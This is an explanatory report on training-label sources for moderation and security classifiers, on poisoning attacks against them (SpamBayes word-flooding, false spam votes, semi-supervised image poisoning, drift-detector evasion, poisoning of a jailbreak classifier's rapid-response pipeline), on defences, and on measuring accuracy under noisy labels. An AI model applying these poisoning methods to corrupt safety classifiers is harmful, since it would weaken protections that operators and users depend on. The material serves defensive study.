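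A similar system at Meta suggests how much new cases can help. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, built a classifier that searches a library of labelled examples for the two safe and two unsafe ones most similar to each prompt. On prompts from an unfamiliar dataset, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.229. Adding 1,691 labelled cases to the library raised this to 0.791. Updating the library takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. But some of the new cases came from the same dataset as the test prompts, and that dataset combined unsafe prompts with harmless photo captions from a different source. Safe and unsafe prompts in real traffic would probably be harder to tell apart.

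Unlike self-labels, retrieval can also adapt to a policy change. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. For each post, the system finds the 16 most similar labelled cases and takes a vote among those that are similar enough. If none are, a person reviews the post.

A policy revision changed the correct label for 20% of the posts. After the team updated the library, the system's average precision was 82.9%, down from 84.6%, and its recall was 82.8%, down from 83.9%. A fine-tuned model fell from about 77% to 65% on both measures. That model appears not to have been retrained, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of changing the policy without retraining.

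Lu and colleagues' system still needed people to supply the new labels. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in the library needed new labels. The researchers warn against storing many nearly identical cases, because a labelling error shared by those cases can win the vote.

### A fast classifier trained by a slow one

Some ads are offensive only next to a particular search. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress" that appears when someone searches for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. Google has to judge about 100 billion such pairs a day, each within milliseconds, which rules out a large language model. Kumar and colleagues therefore used a large model as a teacher for a small one:

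1. Raters label pairs of searches and ads. Majority votes settle disagreements, and the team drops labels from raters who do badly on clear-cut test items. A separate team reviews labels that are likely to be wrong.
2. Software links ads that have similar images or landing pages, then follows the links from known offensive ads to find more candidates. Raters label several thousand of the pairs found this way.
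3. The teacher, a modified Gemini model, trains on the human labels.
4. The teacher labels billions of other pairs, and the small classifier trains only on these teacher labels.

On a human-labelled test set, the new classifier had more than double the area under the precision-recall curve of Google's previous classifier, which was trained only on human labels. In a live test, the new classifier reduced the number of offensive pairs shown to users by more than 80% at the same false positive rate.

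Another Gemini model judged the results of the live test. Kumar and colleagues gave it a different architecture from the teacher's to make shared blind spots less likely. When its judgments differed from those of experts on difficult examples, a panel of policy experts sided with the model more often than with the experts. The two models might still share some mistakes, so the human-labelled test provides important independent support. The new classifier also had a different design from the old one, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

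The teacher's labels helped a great deal even though the teacher had itself learned from human labels. Kumar and colleagues attribute the old classifier's weakness to scarce and inconsistent human labels, and found that deeper versions often just became more confident in their mistakes. A large pretrained model can probably smooth out some of these inconsistencies, as the naive Bayes spam filter did with Cloudmark's errors, and then label far more examples than the raters could.

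To keep up with drift, Google periodically retrains the classifier on fresh data and watches for changes in its average score. The teacher also rescores samples of live traffic to check the small classifier's decisions, but this check can't catch offensive pairs that the teacher also misses. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that ideas of what is offensive change over time, and that Google has to keep paying for new human labels so the models don't go out of date.

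## Poisoning through user reports, unlabelled data and automatic retraining

Most of the wrong labels described so far were honest mistakes, but a service that retrains on live traffic is also exposed to deliberately wrong labels. The people its classifier is meant to stop send some of the items it will train on, and they may also control accounts that can report other people's content. In a poisoning attack, they use this access to change the next version of the classifier.

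Some attackers want the classifier to miss their own content, and others want it to block someone else's. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a company that is bidding for a contract and would benefit if the customer's spam filter discarded rival bids. An attacker can also cause so many false alarms that users turn the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

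### What an attacker can reach

The table shows how an attacker might influence the items a service trains on, their labels, and the service's choice of which items to label.

| Source of labels | The item | The label | The choice of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | By sending it | By reporting from accounts they control | By reporting some items and not others |
| Analysts or crowd workers | By sending it | By deceiving the labeller or becoming one | By making items look ordinary, or by flooding the queue |
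| Self-labels | By sending it | Indirectly, through the items | By sending items the classifier is confident about |
| Teacher labels | By sending it | By writing text that misleads the teacher | Depends on how the service selects items |
| Examples generated from written rules | No access | No access | No access |
| Examples generated from an observed attack | By sending the original attack | The developer sets it | By getting the service to notice the attack |

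Examples generated from written rules are the hardest for outsiders to poison, because developers write the rules and a model writes the text. Generated examples become easier to poison once developers base them on attacks observed in live traffic.

### Correctly labelled spam that ruins a filter

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter on everyone's mail, perhaps once a week. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the header. The organisation always correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam, but they still do damage because they contain a huge number of ordinary words.

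SpamBayes gives each word a score:

score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word).

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "quarterly" appears in 1 spam message and 20 legitimate ones. Its spam score is about 0.05, so the word is good evidence that a message is legitimate. If 101 attack messages containing the word enter the training set as spam, its score rises to about 0.83. The same attack changes the score of a very common word much less. If "meeting" appears in 100 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, its score rises only from 0.09 to 0.16. The attack therefore most distorts the scores of the rarer words that distinguish a person's real correspondence from spam.

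In the experiment, 101 attack messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000. Each contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. After retraining, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. Attack messages built from an English dictionary contained more words but did less damage, because the dictionary lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

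The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. When the attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A filter that ignored extremely long messages would have stopped this version, though the researchers point out that an attacker could adapt to such a rule.

A more selective attack uses fewer words, but the attacker must know something about the message they want to block. The researchers simulated this attack on 20 legitimate messages by guessing part of each message's text and putting those words in spam. When they added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000, correctly guessing 30% of a message's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. A competitor's bids might be easy targets because bids often follow a common template and mention predictable company and product names.

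Better labelling would not have prevented either attack, because every attack message really was spam and even a careful expert would have given it the label the attacker wanted. A filter that combines several kinds of evidence, as SpamAssassin does, is less vulnerable to such attacks.

These were laboratory tests on archived mail, and Nelson and colleagues do not report that spammers used the method.

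### False reports from real accounts

Attacks through user reports have happened in practice. Drawing on his experience protecting Google's services, Bursztein wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam". Gmail faced at least four large attempts like this between late November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say how much they changed the filter's decisions.

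Spammers had used the tactic for years. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes from a large webmail provider. They found that spammers were using software to control many compromised accounts. These accounts sent spam and also voted "not spam" on the spam they received. The votes improved the senders' reputations, so their servers could keep sending for longer.

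False votes have more influence because honest users rarely vote. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains why this was a problem for Gmail, which relied heavily on its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Suppose 1,000 people receive a new scam and 30 report it. If the service treats the 970 unreported copies as legitimate, it trains on 970 wrong labels and 30 correct ones. To reduce this problem, Gmail used several rules of thumb when sampling mail for training.

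The problem is worse in the spam folder. If 200 compromised accounts mark a scam there as legitimate, few honest users will look there and contradict them. A service makes the attack easier if it gives these rare reports a lot of weight because they reveal false alarms.

Reports can also harm innocent people. Bursztein describes a black-market discussion of how to use Google against a competitor. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings. Bursztein advises services not to punish content directly in response to user feedback, but to check first whether the feedback is authentic and whether other evidence supports it. Services should also be careful about whom they blame, because attackers sometimes buy fake likes for somebody else's photo to cover their tracks or to get its owner punished.

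A public vote may depend on very few people. At PhishTank, anyone can submit a suspected phishing site and vote on other submissions. Moore and Clayton found in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* that the most active users dominated PhishTank, which made it particularly easy to manipulate. An attacker who voted honestly for long enough to join this group could influence a large share of decisions.

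### Self-labels need no access to the labels

An attacker who wants to corrupt human labels has to deceive people or control accounts that can report, but may be able to corrupt self-generated labels just by supplying unlabelled items. The classifier predicts each label partly from similar items in its training set, and it may have predicted their labels too. An attacker who controls several unlabelled items can therefore use some of them to influence the predicted label of another.

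Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked image classifiers that learn from a few labelled images and many that they label themselves. In each attempt, he chose one image and a wrong label for it, then added unlabelled images to the training data, designed to make the classifier give the chosen image that label by itself.

The attack succeeded in 67% of attempts when these images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% when they made up 0.5%. Each figure comes from 64 attempts across three datasets and three training methods. Earlier attacks on correctly labelled training sets needed about 1% of the data for a similar result.

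Most of these attempts assumed that the attacker knew at least one labelled training image. Without that knowledge, poisoning 1% of the data made the classifier mislabel the target image every time, and it gave the attacker's chosen label about half the time.

More accurate training methods were easier to poison. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three best methods but rarely against four older ones, which were only about 60% accurate. Carlini suspects that the better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including what the attacker puts there. Adding human labels often reduced the risk, but not always. Increasing the number of labelled images from 40 to 4,000 cut the attack's success rate from five in eight to one in eight for one method, but the rate stayed at seven in eight for another.

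The poisoned classifiers were as accurate as before on other images, so monitoring overall accuracy would not have revealed the attack. DroidEvolver, by contrast, visibly collapsed after poisoning itself without any attacker.

The success rates are for image classifiers from several years ago and may not carry over to text. But Piet and colleagues' self-trained jailbreak detector never faced anyone who sent prompts to influence its next version.

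### Influencing what analysts inspect

Malware analysts can examine only a small part of each month's apps, so an attacker can try to keep an app out of their queue. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, by Yang, Lie and Papernot, tests this attack against CADE and Transcendent, which pick out unfamiliar apps. In most of the tests, analysts inspected a month's 500 most unfamiliar apps and blocked any malware among them. In BODMAS, a dataset of Windows programs, 500 was about 8% of the month's samples.

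To succeed, the attacker needed the classifier to call the malware harmless and the drift detector to leave it out of the 500. The attacker could not change any labels and knew only a tenth of the original training data. In the poisoning tests, the attacker submitted harmless programs that shared a hidden pattern. Analysts correctly labelled them "harmless", and the attacker hoped that later malware with the same pattern would get the same label.

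With CADE, adding more of these programs sometimes lowered the attack's overall success rate. CADE is designed to preserve enough detail to tell individual samples apart, and it had too little room for so many similar programs near the centre of the harmless class. It therefore learned to place programs with the pattern further out, where they looked unfamiliar and went to the analysts. The researchers found a similar effect with Transcendent.

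In attacks that only altered the malware, CADE could flag a heavily altered program as unusual, because it measures a program's distance from the centre of a class. Transcendent could still pass the same program, because in this test it measured distance from the boundary between classes. An attacker who does not know which detector a company uses may therefore choose the wrong alteration.

The tests assumed that analysts always have time for all 500 apps and never make a mistake. An attacker could fill the queue with strange but harmless apps. An analyst who gets through 80 samples a day would need 25 working days to clear 2,000 of them.

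### When retraining multiplies a bad example

Rapid response uses a language model to turn an observed jailbreak into many training examples, so it depends on that jailbreak being genuine. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) reported that corrupting about 1% of the training set caused up to 100% false positives on targeted harmless text or up to 96% false negatives. It also reported that hardening the generating model removed the false positives in the one setting tested.

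Any system that makes many labels from one decision has a similar weakness, including Google's copying of decisions between similar ads.

### People and automatic pipelines

Human review is slow, and attackers benefit from the delay. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Big phish-hunters make small tank vulnerable*, PhishTank took about 16 hours to confirm a suspected phishing site because it had to wait for votes, while a commercial service took eight seconds on average. The two differed much less in coverage, with the commercial service listing 8,730 sites over four weeks and PhishTank 8,296.

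Volunteers can also find bad domains that automated systems miss. Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, found that Web of Trust, a service based on users' ratings, identified bad domains more comprehensively than three automated services. Participation was as uneven as on PhishTank, so a small group of active users does not necessarily produce bad labels.

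People are good at noticing that an item looks odd, even when they can't label it. Carlini gives the example of medical scans. Only a professional can say whether a scan shows a disease, but anyone can reject a picture that obviously isn't a scan. This check takes less work than full labelling. It would have exposed the crude blended images in his main experiments, but he also made more natural-looking versions, and attacks using those succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with 1% of the data poisoned. Having people examine every item closely would stop more attacks, but they could label the items with about the same effort, so the advantage of using unlabelled data would be lost.

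A human check probably works best just before the system turns one example into many. A reviewer who rejects a suspicious prompt at that point can prevent 1,000 bad training examples, whereas one who starts afterwards has to find them among thousands of good ones. Sangfor's security team checks examples at this point, and the check takes only a small part of the time for each update.

### Testing what new data does to the classifier

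A service can test new training data by retraining with and without it and comparing the results. Nelson and colleagues tried this one message at a time. They trained SpamBayes on 20 messages, trained it again with the suspect message added, and counted the errors on 50 other messages. They repeated this with five different samples and rejected the message if it added too many errors on average.

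The test caught all the attack messages that were full of ordinary words and flagged none of the 120 normal spam messages. On average, each of these attack messages caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more of the legitimate messages, while normal spam caused at most 4.4 more errors. But the test could not detect the selective attack, because spam written to block one future bid has little effect on how the filter classifies the messages already in the sample.

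The small samples are important because one message has a lot of influence among 20 but hardly any among 10,000. Retraining a word-counting filter ten times on 20 messages also takes very little compute, while retraining a language model for every prompt would take far too much.

A service with a large model could test whole batches. If a batch of 1,000 items makes the classifier worse, the developer can divide it in half, test each half and continue with the one that does the damage. Narrowing the problem down to a single item would take about ten rounds of two training runs each. This works only if the damage is large enough to measure. A cautious developer might instead discard the whole batch, including the good examples of new attacks.

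Nelson and colleagues also tried to repair the filter by recalculating its thresholds after each round of training, which should protect it from attacks that raise every message's score by a similar amount. The repaired filter no longer classified any legitimate mail as spam. But even when only 1% of the training mail was poisoned, it marked nearly all the spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

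### Limits and reputations for reporters

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. This stops a small group from dominating the training set, but not someone with very many accounts. Ramachandran and colleagues found 1.1 million accounts that appeared to be compromised and voting for spam. Even if each account were limited to one vote per day, together they could cast more than a million false votes daily.

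They found the accounts by grouping them by voting behaviour. Their method was almost ten times as effective as existing methods for finding accounts that send spam, and its false positive rate was 0.17%. At that rate, it would wrongly suspect 170,000 out of 100 million honest accounts. Ignoring those users' votes would do little harm, but closing their accounts would be a serious mistake, so the service should choose a response that fits the error rate.

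A reputation system instead gives more weight to people whose past reports were reliable. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a system that scores each group of near-identical messages by adding up the trust values of the users who reported them as spam, counting only users above a minimum trust level. The system labels the messages as spam once the score passes a threshold, such as a fixed percentage of the number of trusted users.

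Suppose there are 10,000 trusted users, each with a trust value of 1, and the threshold is 0.1% of them. Ten of these users can then flag a spam campaign, while 5,000 new accounts can't flag anything. An attacker could instead report real spam for several months until ten accounts are trusted, then use them to flag a legitimate newsletter. To slow this down, the system raises a user's trust at most once per period.

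Zheleva and colleagues tested the system's usefulness on real complaints, but that data contained no known attempts to manipulate the system. They studied malicious reporters in a simulation and found that the damage stayed within reasonable limits unless the attacker controlled most of the provider's accounts. Even when no one is attacking it, such a system gives new users little influence, including honest users who are the first to receive a new scam.

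### Removing near-duplicates

Poisoned items often resemble one another, so a service can group similar items and remove the large groups or give them less weight. In Carlini's experiments, removing the largest group of similar images completely prevented the attack. The method depends on how the service measures similarity, and he notes that an attacker could defeat it by shifting the images slightly or changing their colours.

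This defence has another drawback in spam and jailbreak detection. Real campaigns also consist of many near-identical items, so the largest group in a week's traffic may be the new attack that the classifier needs to learn. Keeping two or three copies from each group is safer than deleting the group, because the classifier still has examples to learn from and no sender gains influence by repetition.

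Carlini's other defence compares how the classifier's guesses change during training. The guess for a normal image depends a little on many other images, while the guesses for poisoned images closely follow one another. When the attack had worked, the method separated poisoned images from normal ones perfectly. When the attack had failed, it still found all the poisoned images but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others. The normal images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates. The developer has to train twice, once to find the poisoned images and once without them. Carlini expects future attacks to get around this defence too.

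### A fixed test before release

A gate set is a fixed collection of items with trusted human labels that each new version of a classifier must classify accurately before it goes into service. Bursztein recommends including both known attacks and normal content. He also recommends running the new version on live traffic without acting on its decisions, and comparing those decisions with the current version's. A sudden increase in differences is a reason to investigate, though a new version that has correctly learned to detect a new attack will also differ from the current one.

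A gate set would probably have stopped the SpamBayes attack that made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, but it offers much less protection against a narrow attack. Suppose a poisoned filter blocks all mail that mentions one small company, and such mail makes up one message in 50,000. A gate set of 10,000 messages has only about an 18% chance of including at least one of these messages, and a single error would not stop the release. Carlini's attacks on specific images were narrower still.

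Operators can add items to the gate set for targets they particularly want to protect, such as mail from banks and hospitals or prompts about common school subjects. But experts have to label these items and keep them current, and nobody can list every possible target. The set must also stay out of the training data, and its labels can't come from user reports or from the classifier under test.

### Records and rollback

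When developers discover poisoning, they have to find out what else came from the same source. This is much easier if each training example has a record of who sent it, who or what labelled it and, if a model generated it, which earlier example the model used. The developers can then delete a planted jailbreak together with all its variants. For email, these records also require storing information about senders and reporters for longer, which reduces their privacy.

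If a classifier trains on its own labels, the developer has to delete the poisoned items and also redo the labels the classifier produced after training on them. Suppose a poisoned batch enters the training set in week 10 and the developer discovers it in week 14. The classifier has labelled four weeks of traffic in between, and some of those labels may be wrong because of the poison. The developer has to restore the week 9 version, use it to relabel the later traffic without the poisoned items, and retrain. Human labels from those weeks remain usable unless they came from the attacker's accounts.

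Meanwhile, the service runs on an old classifier. Bursztein advises preparing for such incidents, including having a way to delay or halt processing and a list of people to call. Users lose more protection during this time if drift is fast. Returning to last month's version would have made Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector only slightly worse, but an Android malware classifier like the one Chen and colleagues tested would need clean labels much sooner.

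## Measuring accuracy when the reference labels are uncertain

The reference labels in a gate set, or in any other test, contain errors too. When the classifier is very accurate or attacks are very rare, a few wrong labels can change the result completely.

### Circular evaluation

A classifier's predictions always match the labels it generated, so those labels cannot reveal its errors. A spam filter that has wrongly learned to block all invoices will score 100% on a test set it labelled itself. If last month's version of the filter supplies the labels, the test measures only how much it has changed, and correcting an old mistake lowers its score.

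Teacher labels hide errors in a similar way when one model labels both the training and test data. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harassing comments, and the teacher misses 200 of them because the insults are veiled. The classifier learns to miss the same 200 and misses 50 others. Measured against the teacher's labels, its false negative rate is 6% (50 of 800), but its real rate is 25% (250 of 1,000). A better classifier that caught 100 of the veiled insults would appear to raise 100 extra false alarms.

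A gate set avoids both problems because people label it. Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier*, describes a company that uses a classifier to sort support chat requests into about 250 types. He proposes having language models check the classifier's predictions and supply labels for retraining. To test the idea, experts judged 18,000 predictions as right or wrong and chose among the classifier's top five guesses in 12,000 other cases. The language models pass only if they match the experts at least as well as the company's regular annotators do on every measure. The experts are too expensive for routine work, so this benchmark will go out of date unless the company pays for new labels.

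### Spam filters more accurate than their reference labels

Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, measured how much wrong reference labels matter. They used 80,476 messages from TREC's 2005 collection, which the organisers had labelled carefully. For each message, they also drew two labels at random from the judgements of SpamOrHam's volunteers. They trained 17 filters on one set of volunteers' labels and tested them against the other.

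The two volunteer sets disagreed on 10% of the messages, which suggests that about 5% of the volunteers' labels were random mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz defined the correct label as the one most such users would choose.

Mistakes on this scale can hide the differences between good filters. If 6% of the reference labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will have a measured rate between 5.5% and 6.5%. The lower figure applies if all the filter's mistakes are on mislabelled messages, where they look like correct decisions. A filter with a true error rate of 1% will have a measured rate between 5% and 7%, so the worse filter can appear more accurate.

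Their remedy was to build new reference labels from the filters' own scores. They first put the scores on a common scale by replacing each score s with

log(number of spam messages scoring s or less ÷ number of legitimate messages scoring s or more).

Logistic regression then combined the adjusted scores into one label per message. This needs no access to the messages, which helps when the mail is private.

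The table shows the error rates of four filters, with each threshold set so that the filter appears to misclassify equal shares of spam and legitimate mail.

| Filter | Volunteers' labels | TREC labels | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, lower penalty | 6.76% | 1.82% | 0.85% |
| Logistic regression, lower learning rate | 6.90% | 2.13% | 1.26% |
| Logistic regression, standard | 8.30% | 4.27% | 3.61% |
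| Support vector machine, standard | 9.71% | 5.99% | 5.37% |

Lowering the support vector machine's penalty for misclassified training messages reduced its error rate by 30% when measured against the volunteers' labels and by 84% when measured against the combined labels. The filters' ranking by error rate hardly changed, but in the ranking by (1−AUC)%, the modified support vector machine rose from joint eighth with TREC's labels to first with the combined labels. (1−AUC)% is probably more sensitive because a mislabelled message with an extreme score counts as an error against almost every message in the other class.

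To find which of two sets of labels was more accurate, Cormack and Kołcz looked only at messages where the two disagreed, and counted how often an independent third set agreed with each. The third set can contain many errors as long as it is right more often than wrong. When a volunteer's label differed from TREC's, a second volunteer agreed with TREC on 4,068 messages and with the first volunteer on 1,467. By the same test, the modified support vector machine was more accurate than TREC's labels, even though its training labels included the volunteers' mistakes.

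The combined labels bring back some circularity, since all the filters relied on the text of the messages. If a new scam fooled every filter, its combined label would be "legitimate", and missing it would not count as an error for any filter. Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge this risk of "group think" but expect it to affect mainly the size of the measured error rates. The risk is more serious with an adaptive adversary, who is trying to find messages that fool every filter.

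The study also casts doubt on Sculley and Cormack's finding that users' natural labeling mistakes harm filters more than random ones. Cormack and Kołcz attribute much of that difference to errors in the labels used for testing. With better reference labels, filters seemed to perform about equally well with both kinds of mistake.

### Testing in time order with realistic class shares

Even correct labels give a misleading result if the test items differ from those the classifier will face in service. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for a realistic malware test:

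1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious apps come from the same months.
3. The share of malware in the test is close to the real share, which they put at about 10% for Android.

A random split breaks the first condition and usually puts variants of each malware family in both the training and test sets. If the second condition fails, the classifier can separate old apps from new ones by the system functions they call, without learning anything about malware.

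Breaking the third condition changes the F1 score even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of malware and flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, it catches 80 of them and raises 45 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.71. If 900 are malware, it catches 720 and raises 5 false alarms, and the score rises to 0.89.

Pendlebury and colleagues applied these conditions to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, training on the first year and testing on the next two. Drebin, a linear classifier, scored 0.91 with random splits and 0.58 in the realistic test. MaMaDroid, which analyses how functions in an app call one another, scored 0.97 with random splits when 90% of the apps were malware. Its score fell to 0.83 when 10% were malware, and to 0.32 when the test also followed time order.

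The best classifier also depended on the period the test covered. Drebin beat a neural network for the first few months, but the network had the higher average over two years (0.64). When Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 2018 with 259,230 apps, Drebin scored 0.47 and the neural network 0.36. An operator who retrains every month therefore needs a different comparison from one who retrains every few years.

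### What later benchmarks changed

Two datasets can meet all three conditions and still give very different results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on apps from 2014 to 2018 in two such datasets. Scores were consistently higher on APIGraph than on the dataset used to test Transcendent.

One likely reason is where the apps came from. Almost all of APIGraph's harmless apps came from Google Play, while 82% of its malware came from VirusShare, a malware collection. In a separate experiment, Chow and colleagues trained a classifier called HCC on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other markets. It scored 0.94 on a test set drawn the same way and 0.08 on one with the markets swapped. When both classes came from Google Play in training and testing, it scored 0.81. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise markets, so earlier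 results on APIGraph, including those of ADAPT and the contrastive method, may be too optimistic.

Measured accuracy also depends on how many antivirus programs must flag a sample before it is labeled malware. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph to include malware flagged by as few as two programs, HCC's average F1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.77 overall, and from 0.84 to 0.68 over the last 18 months of the data.

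A single split by date can also give a misleading result. On Transcendent's dataset, Drebin's average score for the year after training ranged from 0.63 to 0.80, depending on the training year. Another classifier, MalScan, scored higher than Drebin in the last of four splits but well below it in the other three. Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test with successive training years and reporting both the average and the spread.

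Newer benchmarks cover much longer periods. *LAMDA* (2025) contains over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) cover the same years with 858,859 apps and also record what each app does when it runs. They trained LightGBM, a classifier made of many decision trees, on static features of apps from 2013. Its F1 score was 91.6% on apps from 2014, 40.3% on those from 2016 and 2017, and 35.7% on those from 2018 onwards, though the later scores varied widely from year to year.

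The area under the curve fell much less, from 98.4% in 2014 to 84.0% from 2018 onwards. The classifier could therefore still rank malware above harmless apps fairly well, and a new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but choosing one would require recent labels. Chen and colleagues' method, with 400 new labels a month, still scored 70.5% from 2018 onwards. McNdroid has a larger share of malware than some real services receive, so it is better for measuring decline than for predicting a service's F1 score.

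### How many items people need to label

Most of the work in measuring a false negative rate is finding enough forbidden items. If 0.5% of items are forbidden, people have to label about 40,000 random items to find 200 forbidden ones. Suppose the classifier missed 10 of those 200, or 5%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.03,

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

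The classifier's scores can reduce this work. The operator groups the items by score and labels a larger share of those with high or medium scores. Each label then counts in proportion to the number of items it represents. In the example below, the classifier flags only the high-scoring group, so it misses 250 of 5,000 forbidden items.

| Score | Items | Forbidden items | Items labelled | Items per label |
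|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 4,750 | 500 | 12 |
| Middle | 14,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 4.7 |
| Low | 980,000 | 50 | 9,000 | 109 |

The operator doesn't know in advance how many items are forbidden. On average, the labels in the middle group will identify 43 of them, which represent about 200. With 12,500 labels in total, the usual formula again gives a margin of error of about 3 points.

That margin can be too optimistic, because in this example there is a 63% chance that the low-scoring sample contains no forbidden items. Finding none among 9,000 is compatible with a rate of about 3 in 9,000, or 327 missed items in the whole group. The false negative rate could then be as high as 10%. Labelling 20,000 low-scoring items and finding none would lower this limit to about 7%. This would bring the total to 23,500 labels, still about 40% fewer than with random sampling.

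Skipping the low-scoring group would save most of the work, but the test would miss the attacks the classifier recognises least. Suppose a new jailbreak adds 1,000 forbidden prompts, all with low scores. The actual false negative rate rises to 21%, but an operator who checks only the other two groups still measures 4%. A sample of 9,000 low-scoring items would contain about ten of the missed attacks.

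The large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of the low-scoring items as forbidden, the nine wrong labels will count as 980 attacks that never happened, and the measured false negative rate will be about 21% when the true rate is 5%. A second reviewer should therefore check every low-scoring item that the first one marks as forbidden, which adds very little work.

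### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

A language model can label every item, but its mistakes would bias the result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate this bias and then subtracts it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses the basic version:

estimate = model's rate on the large sample − average of (model label − human label) on the small sample.

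Here a label is 1 for a forbidden post and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose a model marks 8% of 100,000 posts as forbidden. In a separate set of 1,000 posts, the model marks 80 and people mark 60. The model's rate is 2 percentage points too high, so the estimated share of forbidden posts among the 100,000 is 6%.

The benefit depends on how often the model and people disagree about individual posts. Suppose the model wrongly marks 30 of the 1,000 posts and misses 10. The margin of error is then 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the human labels alone. Reaching 1.2 points with only human labels would take about 400 more of them. If the model wrongly marked only five posts and missed five, the margin would fall to 0.6 points, which would take more than 4,000 extra human labels to reach without the model.

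To estimate a false negative rate, the operator can use the method twice, first to estimate the share of all items that are both forbidden and missed, then to estimate the share that are forbidden. The rate is the first estimate divided by the second. When attacks are rare, people still need to label enough forbidden items to measure how often the model misses them.

A poor model can make the basic estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers only 68% of the time. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to win, agreement this low would increase the estimate's variance by about 27%.

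*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the basic version. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and a suitable λ keeps the variance no higher than with human labels alone. In the example of chatbot answers, the best λ is about 0.37 and would reduce the variance by about 13%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* instead trains a simple classifier to predict where the model and people will agree, so that the estimate can leave out the model's less reliable labels.

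All these estimates treat the human labels as correct, so they inherit any errors in them. The human-labelled items must also be separate from those used to develop the model. If a developer adjusts a prompt until it works well on the 1,000 human-labelled posts, the measured bias will be too small.

According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume that the choice of items for people to label doesn't depend on earlier labels. Active learning breaks this assumption. Newer versions of the method can allow for this, but an operator should not put labels from active learning into the basic formula as if they came from a random sample.

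Drift can make an old correction inaccurate. In the example above, the operator subtracts 2 percentage points from the model's rate of 8%. Suppose three months later, new slang has raised the true share of forbidden posts to 9%, but the model doesn't recognise the slang and still marks 8%. The old correction gives 6%, which is further from the truth than the model's uncorrected rate. More model labels would make the wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it. The operator needs a new human-labelled sample from the same period as the posts being measured.

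Model labels can help detect drift earlier when combined with fresh human labels. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) tested this with e-values, which measure the evidence against a claim and can be checked at any time without making false alarms more likely. The experiment simulated drift by corrupting more and more labels over time. Combining human and model labels revealed the drift much sooner than using the same human labels alone. Filling in the missing human labels with the model's predictions triggered an alarm even earlier, but that alarm was false because the drift was not yet large enough to make the tested claim untrue.
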